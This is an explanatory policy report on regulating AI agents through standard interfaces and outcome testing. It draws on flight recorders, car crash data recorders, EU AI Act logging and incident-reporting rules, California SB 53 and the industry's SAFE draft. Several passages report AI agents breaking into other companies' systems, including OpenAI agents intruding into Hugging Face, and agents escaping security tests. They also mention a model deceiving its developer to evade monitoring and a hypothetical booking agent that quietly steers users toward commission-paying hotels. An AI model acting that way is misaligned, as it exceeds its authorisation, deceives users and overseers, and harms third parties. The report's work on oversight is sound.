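# Regulating the Interfaces of AI Systems and Testing Their Outcomes

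## What it means to regulate interfaces and test outcomes

Regulating an AI system at its interfaces means that the law sets technical standards only for the points where the system exchanges data or actions with outside people, services, other AI systems or authorities. Regulators judge the rest of the system, its internals, by measuring what the system does. The internals are everything behind the interfaces: the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), its training data and methods, its architecture, the reasoning it produces before it acts, and the developer's procedures.

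The approach matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or services, often taking many steps without a human approving each one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents, unlike chatbots, interact directly with the world beyond their users, such as with a flight-booking website. Proposals for legal standards usually concern four interfaces. They might require a developer to deliver records of a failure in a common format (incident data export), let outsiders verify who runs an agent (agent identification), use a common protocol for messages between agents, or mark content that AI has made or altered (provenance signals).

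The full proposal bundles three claims:

- The law should mandate standards at the interfaces.
- It should mandate none for the internals.
- Tests of outcomes should cover the internals instead.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. Chan and colleagues argue for shared protocols outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure, to complement work on the agent itself, much as a city needs both driver training and traffic lights. Their position is compatible with laws on how developers train their models. They don't call for mandates, since they write mainly for the researchers and developers who would build the protocols. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, also want open standards for communication between AI systems, but would have governments encourage adoption through procurement or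 tax benefits. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, prefer voluntary private standards.

Others would regulate companies' internal practices. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), would hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards, and three US states already have statutes on such frameworks. The EU AI Act does nearly the opposite of the interface proposal. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the Act specifies no format for an agent's session log. The recording requirement applies from December 2027 to some high-risk systems and from August 2028 to the rest.

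Some sources support testing outcomes without making the other two claims. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) proposes centering oversight on continuous, independent assessment of real-world behavior within a "safety management system" for AI, an approach that doesn't depend on a standard interface. Australia's Productivity Commission advised its government in 2024 to "regulate outcomes where possible", and Yoo (2026) quotes this advice with approval in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*.

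### Rules about means, results and planning

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output.

A design standard intervenes when a company acts, by telling it how to build or do something. For example, *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) says that marketing emails in the US, the UK, the EU and Canada must include a one-click unsubscribe button. Most regulation has traditionally prescribed means in this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016).

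A performance standard specifies a required result but not how to achieve it. For example, under a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, a factory may install better ventilation or switch to another chemical, as long as the measured exposure stays below the limit.

Management-based regulation requires a company to plan. US rules for meat and poultry plants have worked this way since 1996, through a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant identifies what could contaminate the food at each stage, picks the points where it can control each hazard, sets its own limits there, and keeps records that inspectors may read.

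In these terms, an interface mandate is a design standard because it dictates a format or protocol, and outcome testing is how a regulator would enforce a performance standard. The proposal excludes management-based rules because a developer's planning is part of the internals.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that design standards are viable where firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays stable, and that performance standards are viable where the government can measure the result, or a good proxy for it, at low cost. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for making firms plan. The internals of AI systems fairly clearly fail the condition for design standards, because developers keep changing their methods and a rule that prescribed a training technique could be obsolete before it took effect. So far the framework favors the proposal. But the choice between performance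 standards and planning rules depends on how well anyone can measure harmful behavior. Meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is a poor way to detect microbes, and that is part of why regulators turned to HACCP. If tests similarly miss dangerous behavior in AI systems, the same reasoning leads to rules on how developers plan and monitor. ARI wants roughly this kind of rule, and a ban on mandates for the internals excludes it.

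One weakness of planning rules is that a firm can write a plan without carrying it out. A Massachusetts law, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow those plans.

### Modularity and the appeal of interfaces

The idea of treating interfaces and internals differently comes from the theory of modularity. Langlois (1999) describes modularity as breaking a complex system into pieces that communicate only through standardized interfaces, which avoids an unmanageable tangle of connections. The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed the theory in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Their companion paper, *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin 2002), distinguishes "visible" modules from "hidden" ones. Visible modules embody the design rules that everyone must follow for the parts to work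 together. Design decisions in a hidden module affect no other module, so its maker can replace the design with a better one without asking anyone.

Clark and Baldwin value the freedom to swap a part later as a financial option, which gives a right without an obligation. The option is worth more when the part has a lot of room to improve, and less when experiments are expensive or many other parts depend on that part. By that logic, a law that froze the internals of AI systems would remove an unusually valuable option, because those are the parts still improving fastest.

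IBM's System/360 computers are the classic example. IBM split the design into modules, and other companies began to sell peripheral devices that plugged into it. Baldwin, looking back on the book, counts 12 new subindustries between 1965 and 1975 and more than 200 new firms by 1980, 80% of which made modules rather than whole systems. No law required IBM to open those interfaces. The newcomers attached their devices without IBM's permission, at connection points IBM had designed for its own products. IBM sued and mostly won, but by then its rivals had established themselves and its customers routinely demanded open interfaces. The history is better evidence for standard interfaces than for laws requiring them.

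Another reason for lawmakers to prefer the interface is that regulators can observe it. They can send an agent a request and read the reply without access to the model's weights. Interfaces should also tend to change more slowly than the models behind them, because good designers build in only the assumptions they expect to last. But some interfaces still change quickly. In September 2025 Google presented the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, which it wanted to use to automate the final step of a transaction, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, and released version 0.2, which introduces payments with no human present, so a statute that copied the first version would already need amending.

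The best reason for a mandate is that some interfaces are useless unless others share them. Chan and colleagues observe that a communication protocol helps only if both parties can use it, and an agent identifier only if other parties recognize it. The first developer to adopt one therefore does the work for little benefit. Faveri and colleagues add that incumbents naturally want to protect their own closed systems. A legal duty can overcome both obstacles. The argument is much weaker for mechanisms that let a person intervene in or undo an agent's actions, which Chan and colleagues think are useful immediately, even if few adopt them.

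Modularity theory is less useful for safety. Clark and Baldwin consider a design choice hidden when the other modules keep working whatever the designer decides, but such a choice can still hurt someone. Baldwin also warns that overlooked dependencies between modules can cause delays, unpredictable behavior and, in extreme cases, the failure of the whole system. Tracing these dependencies is so expensive that most companies wait for the errors to appear.

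### A booking agent and its four interfaces

Suppose a traveler asks an AI agent to book three nights in Lisbon for no more than 600 euros. The agent passes the hotel search to a sub-agent run by another company. The sub-agent trades offers with the hotel's agent, the traveler approves one offer, and the first agent pays the hotel.

Companies already offer or have demonstrated most of this. In September, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) described an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. In November, four companies, including Mastercard and the travel-technology firm Travelport, announced a demonstration in which an agent searched for, booked and paid for a flight in a live transaction, but they gave no date for a commercial service (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026).

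| Interface | Where it appears in the booking | What stays inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identification | The hotel checks which person or company stands behind the agent that wants a room | Which model runs behind the identifier, and how its developer trained it |
| Messages between agents | The agent instructs the sub-agent, which trades offers with the hotel's agent | How the agent weighs one offer against another |
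| Provenance signals | The hotel's agent sends a photo of the room, with a signed record that AI altered it | The image model and its training data |
| Incident data export | The sub-agent books the wrong month, and the traveler, the hotel or a regulator receives the records | The reasoning behind the mistake, unless the format includes it |

Payment relies on both identification and messaging. In the November demonstration, the user approved a particular booking and price, and a Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction so that the payment would stop if the two did not match. The agent never saw the card number. This is a strong example of the value of interface standards, because the protection works regardless of which model the agent uses or how badly it reasons.

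It protects only what the traveler approved, though. Suppose the agent quietly favors hotels that pay its operator a commission, so the traveler approves a worse room than 600 euros could have bought. The agent would still pass a conformance test, which checks whether an implementation follows a technical standard, because the approval is valid, the identifier is genuine and every message has the right format. An outcome test could catch the problem. A tester would work out the best available offer for each of a few hundred requests, send the requests to the agent, and measure how far its choices fall short. People who claim that testing can replace rules for the internals are betting that testers can do something like this for every harm that matters, including ones much harder to score than a hotel price.

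The example also shows that the boundary between interface and internals can depend on who runs the sub-agent. Messages to the sub-agent cross an interface because another company runs it. If the first company wrote its own sub-agent, the same messages would become internals, and a standard for messages between systems would no longer cover them. Chan and colleagues note that a communication protocol can serve agents within one business as well as agents of different businesses, but an interface mandate covers only messages between businesses. A company could therefore avoid part of the mandate by bringing the work in-house.

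### Four questions for any mandate

Some interface mandates are easy to write but not worth having. To judge a mandate, a regulator needs to ask what harm it addresses, whether anyone can check compliance from outside, who can evade it, and how far it forces changes inside the system.

An identifier helps a hotel that receives thousands of fake reservations from agents, but not a traveler whose agent takes commissions. Chan and colleagues also match remedies to threats. They think communication protocols matter most when agents fail to cooperate with each other, and mechanisms for stepping in or undoing actions matter most for misuse and for agents that pursue the wrong goals. They think identifiers have some value against both.

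Compliance is easiest to check when ordinary use tests it, as when someone who receives a marketing email clicks the unsubscribe button. It is harder for the hotel, which can verify that an identifier carries a valid signature but has to trust whoever vouched for the operator. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. Research they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Incident records are even harder to check, because a file can match the required format and still omit the one action that mattered. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability law, recommends a presumption that would treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design against the party that controlled the logging.

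An established travel company has reason to comply with a mandate because it wants hotels to accept its agent, while a fraudster would rather stay anonymous and evade it. Chan and colleagues warn that certifying companies could achieve little if large numbers of users modify and run their own agents. Even when a hotel knows the vendor, tracing an agent to an account is hard. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the hotel sees what the agent did, but the vendor holds the logs that link each session to an account and has no efficient way to find the right session. The paper calls for a protocol that would turn the hotel's observation into a request the vendor can quickly resolve, and that would cope with determined adversaries as well as careless operators. A mandate that only honest companies obey is a poor defense against fraud, but it may still be worthwhile where most of the harm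 comes from those companies' mistakes.

Regulating an interface can require changes inside the system, which bears directly on the claim that the law should leave the internals alone. Feng and colleagues, who studied 22 agentic systems, propose rules for user interfaces precisely because such rules "demand changes" deeper in the system. For example, they suggest that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory. The developer would then have to store the memory in a form people can read, and the agent would have to act on the edits. A legislature could therefore regulate much of a system's internals while claiming to regulate only its interface.

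Interface mandates vary widely in how much of a system they affect. A required message format may need only a translator at the system's edge, but exporting incident data takes much more. *Acting with AI* lists prompts, tool calls, approvals, system state and permissions among the records a company should preserve in tamper-evident form, and the developer has to build that recording into the agent before it is used.

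## Flight recorders and crash data recorders

US airlines have had to install crash-protected flight recorders on some airplanes since 1958, and people who want standard records of AI failures now cite these devices as a model. A large airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and engine thrust, and a cockpit voice recorder, which picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and engine noise. Both record in a loop, so new data overwrite the oldest.

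### What an airliner must record

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule on flight data, 14 CFR 121.344, lists 91 measurements (eCFR, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*). An airliner built after August 19, 2002 must record the first 88, which run from time and airspeed to the force pilots apply to the controls. A Boeing 737 must also record the last three, which concern its yaw damper and standby rudder valve.

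About a third of the parameters are required only "when an information source is installed", so the airline doesn't have to add a sensor just to record them. The others are always required, so the manufacturer has to design an airplane that can supply them. Many parameters describe the airplane's internal state, such as hydraulic pressure, the status of the electrical buses and computer failures. The recorder is like an interface in that it gives outsiders data in a prescribed form, but the mandate also covers much of the airplane's internal workings.

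The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane Flight Recorder Specifications* (2012) set a range, an accuracy, a resolution and a sampling interval for each recorded parameter. Vertical acceleration can change quickly, so the recorder must sample it every 0.125 seconds, to a resolution of 0.004 g. It must sample altitude and airspeed every second and landing gear position every four seconds. The airline must keep at least the last 25 hours of data and documentation that lets an investigator convert the stored numbers into feet, knots or degrees.

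The recording also has to survive the crash. Regulators made the first tests too easy, then made them harder as recorders failed. The table compares the original US standard, from Grossi's *Aviation Recorder Overview* (2006), with later requirements from the same paper and from *Black box flight recorders*, a fact sheet by the ATSB, Australia's accident investigator.

| Test | First US standard for data recorders | Later standard |
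| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | 100 g | 3,400 g for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for 30 minutes, over half the recorder | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes, over the whole recorder |
| Smoldering fire | None | 260 °C for 10 hours |
| Crushing | None | 5,000 pounds for 5 minutes on each axis |
| Piercing | None | 500 pounds dropped 10 feet onto a quarter-inch contact point |
| Sea water | 36 hours | 30 days |
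| Water pressure | None | Equivalent to a depth of 20,000 feet |

When the FAA (1964) wrote its first rule on voice recorders, it had evidence that the flight recorder had broken open in 13 of 15 severe accidents. Recorders then moved to magnetic tape. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-92-45 through -48* (1992) describes six accidents since 1989 in which fire destroyed the tapes, including one in Ontario where the airplane burned for about two hours. Official approval of tape recorders included a fire test, but Grossi explains that the standard had no detailed test protocol, which let poor designs through, and that it didn't require a test in a long fire.

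### How the mandate came about

After a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US regulator, ordered airlines to install a recording device. It withdrew the order in 1944 because of wartime shortages, tried again in 1947, and gave up a year later because nobody made a suitable device.

Jet travel made the problem more urgent. Between 1952 and 1954, seven crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, killed 110 people. According to the National Museum of Australia, several of the planes broke up at high altitude, leaving no survivors, witnesses or immediate clues. David Warren, a chemist at an Australian government laboratory, attended an inconclusive meeting about the crashes. He proposed recording the pilots' voices together with instrument readings, but his superiors showed little interest.

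The third US attempt to require flight recorders succeeded. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) describes the dispute. Supporters believed that recorders might have helped in about 25% of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents called the benefit highly exaggerated and estimated the cost to scheduled airlines at $9 million over five years. The Board compromised by covering only large airplanes certified to fly above 25,000 feet and requiring recorders to log only time, airspeed, altitude, vertical acceleration and heading. It reasoned that these airplanes would fly in conditions that civil aviation knew little about, whereas recorders on older types would mostly provide information about designs engineers already understood. By the same reasoning, recording requirements for AI would apply first to the newest kinds of agent.

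A Fokker F27 crashed at Mackay, Australia, in June 1960, killing 29 people. The inquiry could not establish the cause. It recommended putting recorders on all airliners, and the government adopted the recommendation the following year. In 1967 Australia became the first country to require both data and voice recorders.

After that, the US requirements improved slowly. A 1972 rule expanded the list of parameters but exempted older designs, so even a newly built Boeing 737 could record only the five parameters set in 1957. Grossi reports that investigators asked for better recorders for 30 years and that the FAA repeatedly refused because of cost. Two fatal 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, led to the 1997 rule that made airlines record both the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces. The deadline for the parameters specific to the 737 was February 2011. A recording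 standard can therefore stay stable for decades without being adequate, and the people who read the records may know what is missing long before any rule requires it.

The length of voice recordings followed the same pattern. The first voice recorders kept 30 minutes and later ones kept two hours. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two airplanes before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation by the time the airline understood how serious the event was. US investigators had counted at least 28 events with overwritten recordings by the time the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the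 United Nations agency for air travel, had already adopted the same length for large commercial aircraft built from 2021.

The FAA estimated that the longer recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, or about $151 million for the roughly 30,000 aircraft that manufacturers will build over 20 years. Replacing the recorders in some 23,000 existing aircraft would cost about $582 million. Congress has nevertheless ordered airlines to retrofit their existing airliners by May 2030. Logging is probably also cheaper to design into an AI agent than to add after companies have built services around it.

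### Who reads the recordings

After a US plane crash, the recorders go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but can't write aviation rules, so it is free to criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator whose decisions may have contributed to the crash. Barry Sweedler, a former director of the NTSB's office of safety recommendations, said that an average of 88% of its aviation recommendations were accepted over five years. The FAA can still refuse, and the NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* criticizes it for citing privacy, security and cost as reasons not to require video recorders in cockpits.

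Voice recordings get special protection. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* describes a committee that listens to the audio and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the FAA, the airline, the makers of the airplane and its engines, and the pilots' union. Congress forbids the NTSB to release the audio. The NTSB releases only the relevant parts of the transcript, at a hearing or when most of the factual reports come out. The FAA's own rules also bar it from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a license.

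These limits reflect a wider principle. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can pursue blame in separate proceedings. Keeping the two separate helps investigators because pilots, mechanics and manufacturers are more likely to explain a mistake to someone who isn't building a case against them.

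Limits on the use of cockpit recordings don't always hold. In comments on the 25-hour rule, the Independent Pilots Association, a union, asserted that other countries use the recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13. Other pilots feared that a longer recording would expose what they had said on earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that it had never received a report of its own staff misusing a recording, but conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting the recorder back.

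Recorders reveal little about near misses that nobody investigates. US aviation collects reports of these through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in written accounts of things that went wrong. NASA has no power to punish them, and its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, this system is the model for the SAFE exchange, an industry proposal for reporting AI incidents.

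A law that required only the export of AI incident records would create the recorder without these protections. Every record could go straight to a regulator's enforcement staff or a plaintiff's lawyer, so developers would have a reason to record as little as the format allows.

### Cars: a standard only for those who record

US regulation of crash data recorders in cars is much lighter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote Part 563 of its regulations in 2006. As NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) explains, the rule applies only to light vehicles whose maker has chosen to install a recorder. Those recorders must capture 15 data elements, including:

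- vehicle speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the driver was braking
- the change in velocity during the crash
- whether the driver wore a seat belt
- how long the front airbags took to deploy
- whether the recorder saved a complete file.

The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for downloading the data is commercially available. The rule is close to a pure interface mandate, since it standardizes the output but lets the company decide whether to record. The survival requirements are also modest: the data must survive NHTSA's standard frontal and side crash tests, but *Survivability of Event Data Recorder Data in Exposure to High Temperature* (2015) points out that real cars also burn, sink and suffer worse crashes.

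Nearly every manufacturer installs a recorder anyway. NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles of model year 2021 had one that met the standard. The agency proposed a mandate in 2012 but dropped it in 2019 because installation was almost universal. Carmakers usually put the recorder in the computer that controls the airbags, which already has the crash sensors, so the extra cost is small. An "if equipped" rule might also work for AI companies that already log their agents' actions to find bugs or settle billing disputes.

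Before the 2024 amendment, recorders kept the last five seconds before a crash and took two samples a second. A Virginia Tech study for NHTSA found that five seconds missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of the cases studied, so the amendment requires 20 seconds. It also raises the rate to ten samples a second, and together the two changes multiply the readings of each element by about 20.

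After manufacturers objected to the original deadline of September 2027, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave them until September 2028 to equip the first quarter of their vehicles and until September 2031 to equip all of them. The industry's trade association had warned that the earlier date might lead companies to disable their recorders. Airlines could not do this, because their airplanes may not fly without one. A voluntary system can therefore leave the regulator in a weak position when it wants better data, even if almost every car has a recorder.

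Cars also lack aviation's separation of investigation from blame. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, but a court can order their release, and lawyers use them to argue about fault. Nearly 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, so no agency could investigate every road crash the way the NTSB investigates an airline crash. Most AI failures will probably be like car crashes, too numerous for a full inquiry into each. A common format that lets researchers pool thousands of records may then be more useful than a board of expert investigators.

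### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation regulators also control how manufacturers design airplanes, so aviation doesn't support mandating interfaces alone. A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design, before airlines can carry passengers in a new model. The airworthiness standards for large airplanes, in Part 25 of the FAA's regulations, cover structures, engines, controls and electrical systems in detail. For software, the FAA accepts an industry standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives for how the developer plans, writes, reviews and tests the code. The objectives are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, regulators combine design, performance and planning rules, and the recorder helps them find out where those rules failed.

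Flight recorders helped investigators establish the cause of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A faulty reading from one sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA let the airplane fly again only after Boeing had redesigned the software to compare two sensors. A regulator restricted to interfaces would have received the same evidence but would have had no authority to require that change. The crashes also reflect badly on certification, since the FAA had approved the original design. As a supporter of outcome testing could point out, a simulator test with a failed sensor would have exposed the danger, but a tester would have been much more likely to choose that test after learning that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which is a fact about the internals.

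The recorders also differ in what they capture. Altitude means the same thing on a Boeing and an Airbus, and an engineer can check a recorded value against the real one. Some of an agent's log is nearly as clear. An entry showing that the booking agent in Lisbon paid a hotel 540 euros at 14:02 means the same thing whichever model made the payment. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, was describing this kind of record when he told Axios that an agent's harness, the software around the model that handles its tool calls, "is the flight recorder".

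The harness can show what an agent did, but explaining why is harder. A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice, and the numbers inside the model have no agreed units. Similarly, Grossi says that early flight recorders let investigators work out at best what had happened, without much certainty about why. The voice recorder helped, although speech isn't a measurement of a known quantity either. A pilot's words are evidence about the pilot's thinking, and a committee of people with different interests has to interpret them. Investigators could treat a model's written reasoning in much the same way, provided that nobody takes it for a measurement.

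Sometimes the decisive evidence is outside the mandatory record. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the flight data tape. Investigators took memory chips from the engine controllers to the manufacturer's facility, where its proprietary software recovered fault messages from the previous 390 hours of operation. The messages from the left engine contained details about the thrust reverser that had deployed in flight. Nobody had designed those chips to survive a crash or help an investigator. A regulator entitled only to an AI company's standard export could not demand the equivalent data, so an incident law would need to let regulators ask for more.

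AI investigators have an advantage over air crash investigators because a developer can run the same model again on the recorded inputs, hundreds of times if necessary, and count how often the failure recurs. This works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the replies it received from other services, and has kept them for long enough. If an agent books a trip for the wrong month and the traveler finds out only on arrival, even a recording of the last 25 hours would be of little use.

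## Exporting incident data from AI systems

Before an investigator can study an AI failure, someone has to log the agent's actions, recognize that the event should be reported, convert the log into a format outsiders can read, and send it without revealing passwords or private data. Someone else then has to compare it with other reports before anyone learns much from it. A mandate can standardize the format of these records, but a lot of information is lost before anyone fills one in.

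### What goes into the log

Most of an agent's log comes from the harness. *Acting with AI* lists prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Investigators also need to know which version of the model was running and on whose behalf. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) adds versioned policies and a record of changes to the agent's memory. Memory is easy to overlook. If a booking agent pays too much for a central hotel in June because it noted in March that its user likes them, the log of the June session may not include that note.

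Logging at scale is practical. Uber uses a tool to reconstruct the chain of an agent's actions in more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). At that rate, six months of logs would cover about 36 million sessions.

The company that runs the agent usually runs the log too, so it could edit the log after a failure. A common defense is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if the text changes. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

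h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

Altering entry 40 therefore changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it also has to deposit recent fingerprints with an outsider, perhaps every hour. Even then, the chain protects only what the harness recorded.

Exported logs also lack context when agents from different companies interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach. Likewise, no single organization can export all the logs of these interactions. The company behind a booking agent can export the messages it exchanged with another company's sub-agent, but it can't export the sub-agent's prompts. An investigator would need both companies' logs and a shared session number to match them.

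The EU AI Act leaves the contents of the log almost as open as its format. Article 12 requires the log to record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer (the organization that uses it) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

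These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, lists only one published standard as of October 2026, on quality management. A logging standard is still in development. Companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply, but they may comply in other ways, so Europe could end up with a common log format that no law requires. Many older systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems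 meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### Which events the law covers

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the kinds of harm that count: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

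The postponement covers only the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Article 73's reporting duty has therefore applied since August 2, 2026, but it arguably covers no systems until the definition takes effect in December 2027.

Article 55 of the Act already imposes a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

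California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models and sets a high threshold. A "critical safety incident" under the law is one of four things:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
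- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses similar definitions but allows only 72 hours, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

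According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for reporting. That seems a fair reading of the law, whose loss-of-control clause requires a death or an injury. But it means that a state with a reporting law can still receive no report of an event that experts badly want to study. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

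A weakness of all these deadlines is that they run from when the company notices an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never miss one. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies' own disclosures, the companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

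### The SAFE draft

The industry's proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), has a much lower threshold. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the draft on August 4, 2026 as a request for comments. As Axios reported, members would agree to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization
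- breaches confidential information
- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorization.

They would also report certain near misses. Reporting would not depend on injury or a minimum loss, so the exchange would learn of break-ins that fall below California's threshold.

The draft also covers cases where the agent, or the people running it, mistook a real target for a simulated one, an excuse that came up after several agents broke out of security tests. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A belief that the environment was simulated may help to explain an incident, but the member still has to report it. This is a sensible rule for an interface standard, because outsiders can establish that an agent entered a real server but can't easily establish what the model took the server to be. The third trigger is weaker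 because it depends on what the operator suspected, which will be less if the operator doesn't look closely.

After a reportable event, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, by the count in TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026). They include prompts, execution traces, tool calls, agent identities, permissions, credentials and human approvals. Members would then follow this timetable:

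| Deadline | Action |
| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the fixes |

With four business days to report, a member that discovers a break-in on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday, while New York would require a report by Sunday if the event met its threshold. The public report is also not guaranteed, because the draft makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted. A company that expects a lawsuit could easily cite such a constraint.

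Under the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), SAFE would review the whole system around an agent, including models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and supply chains. These reviews would cover much more than the interface, but companies would join voluntarily. Government agencies could take part only as observers without control.

The biggest gap is in the alliance's membership. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when it published the draft, so the exchange would have had no right to a report from the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

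### From logs to comparable reports

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory for anyone who adopts it. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the economic context, the data and the model. The framework has no deadlines and no enforcement. It is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, and the European Commission wanted its own scheme to align with it, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

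| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Machine-readable format required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Serious harm or a violation of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authority of the country where the incident occurred | No, though a draft form has fixed fields |
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No, though the Commission has published a template |
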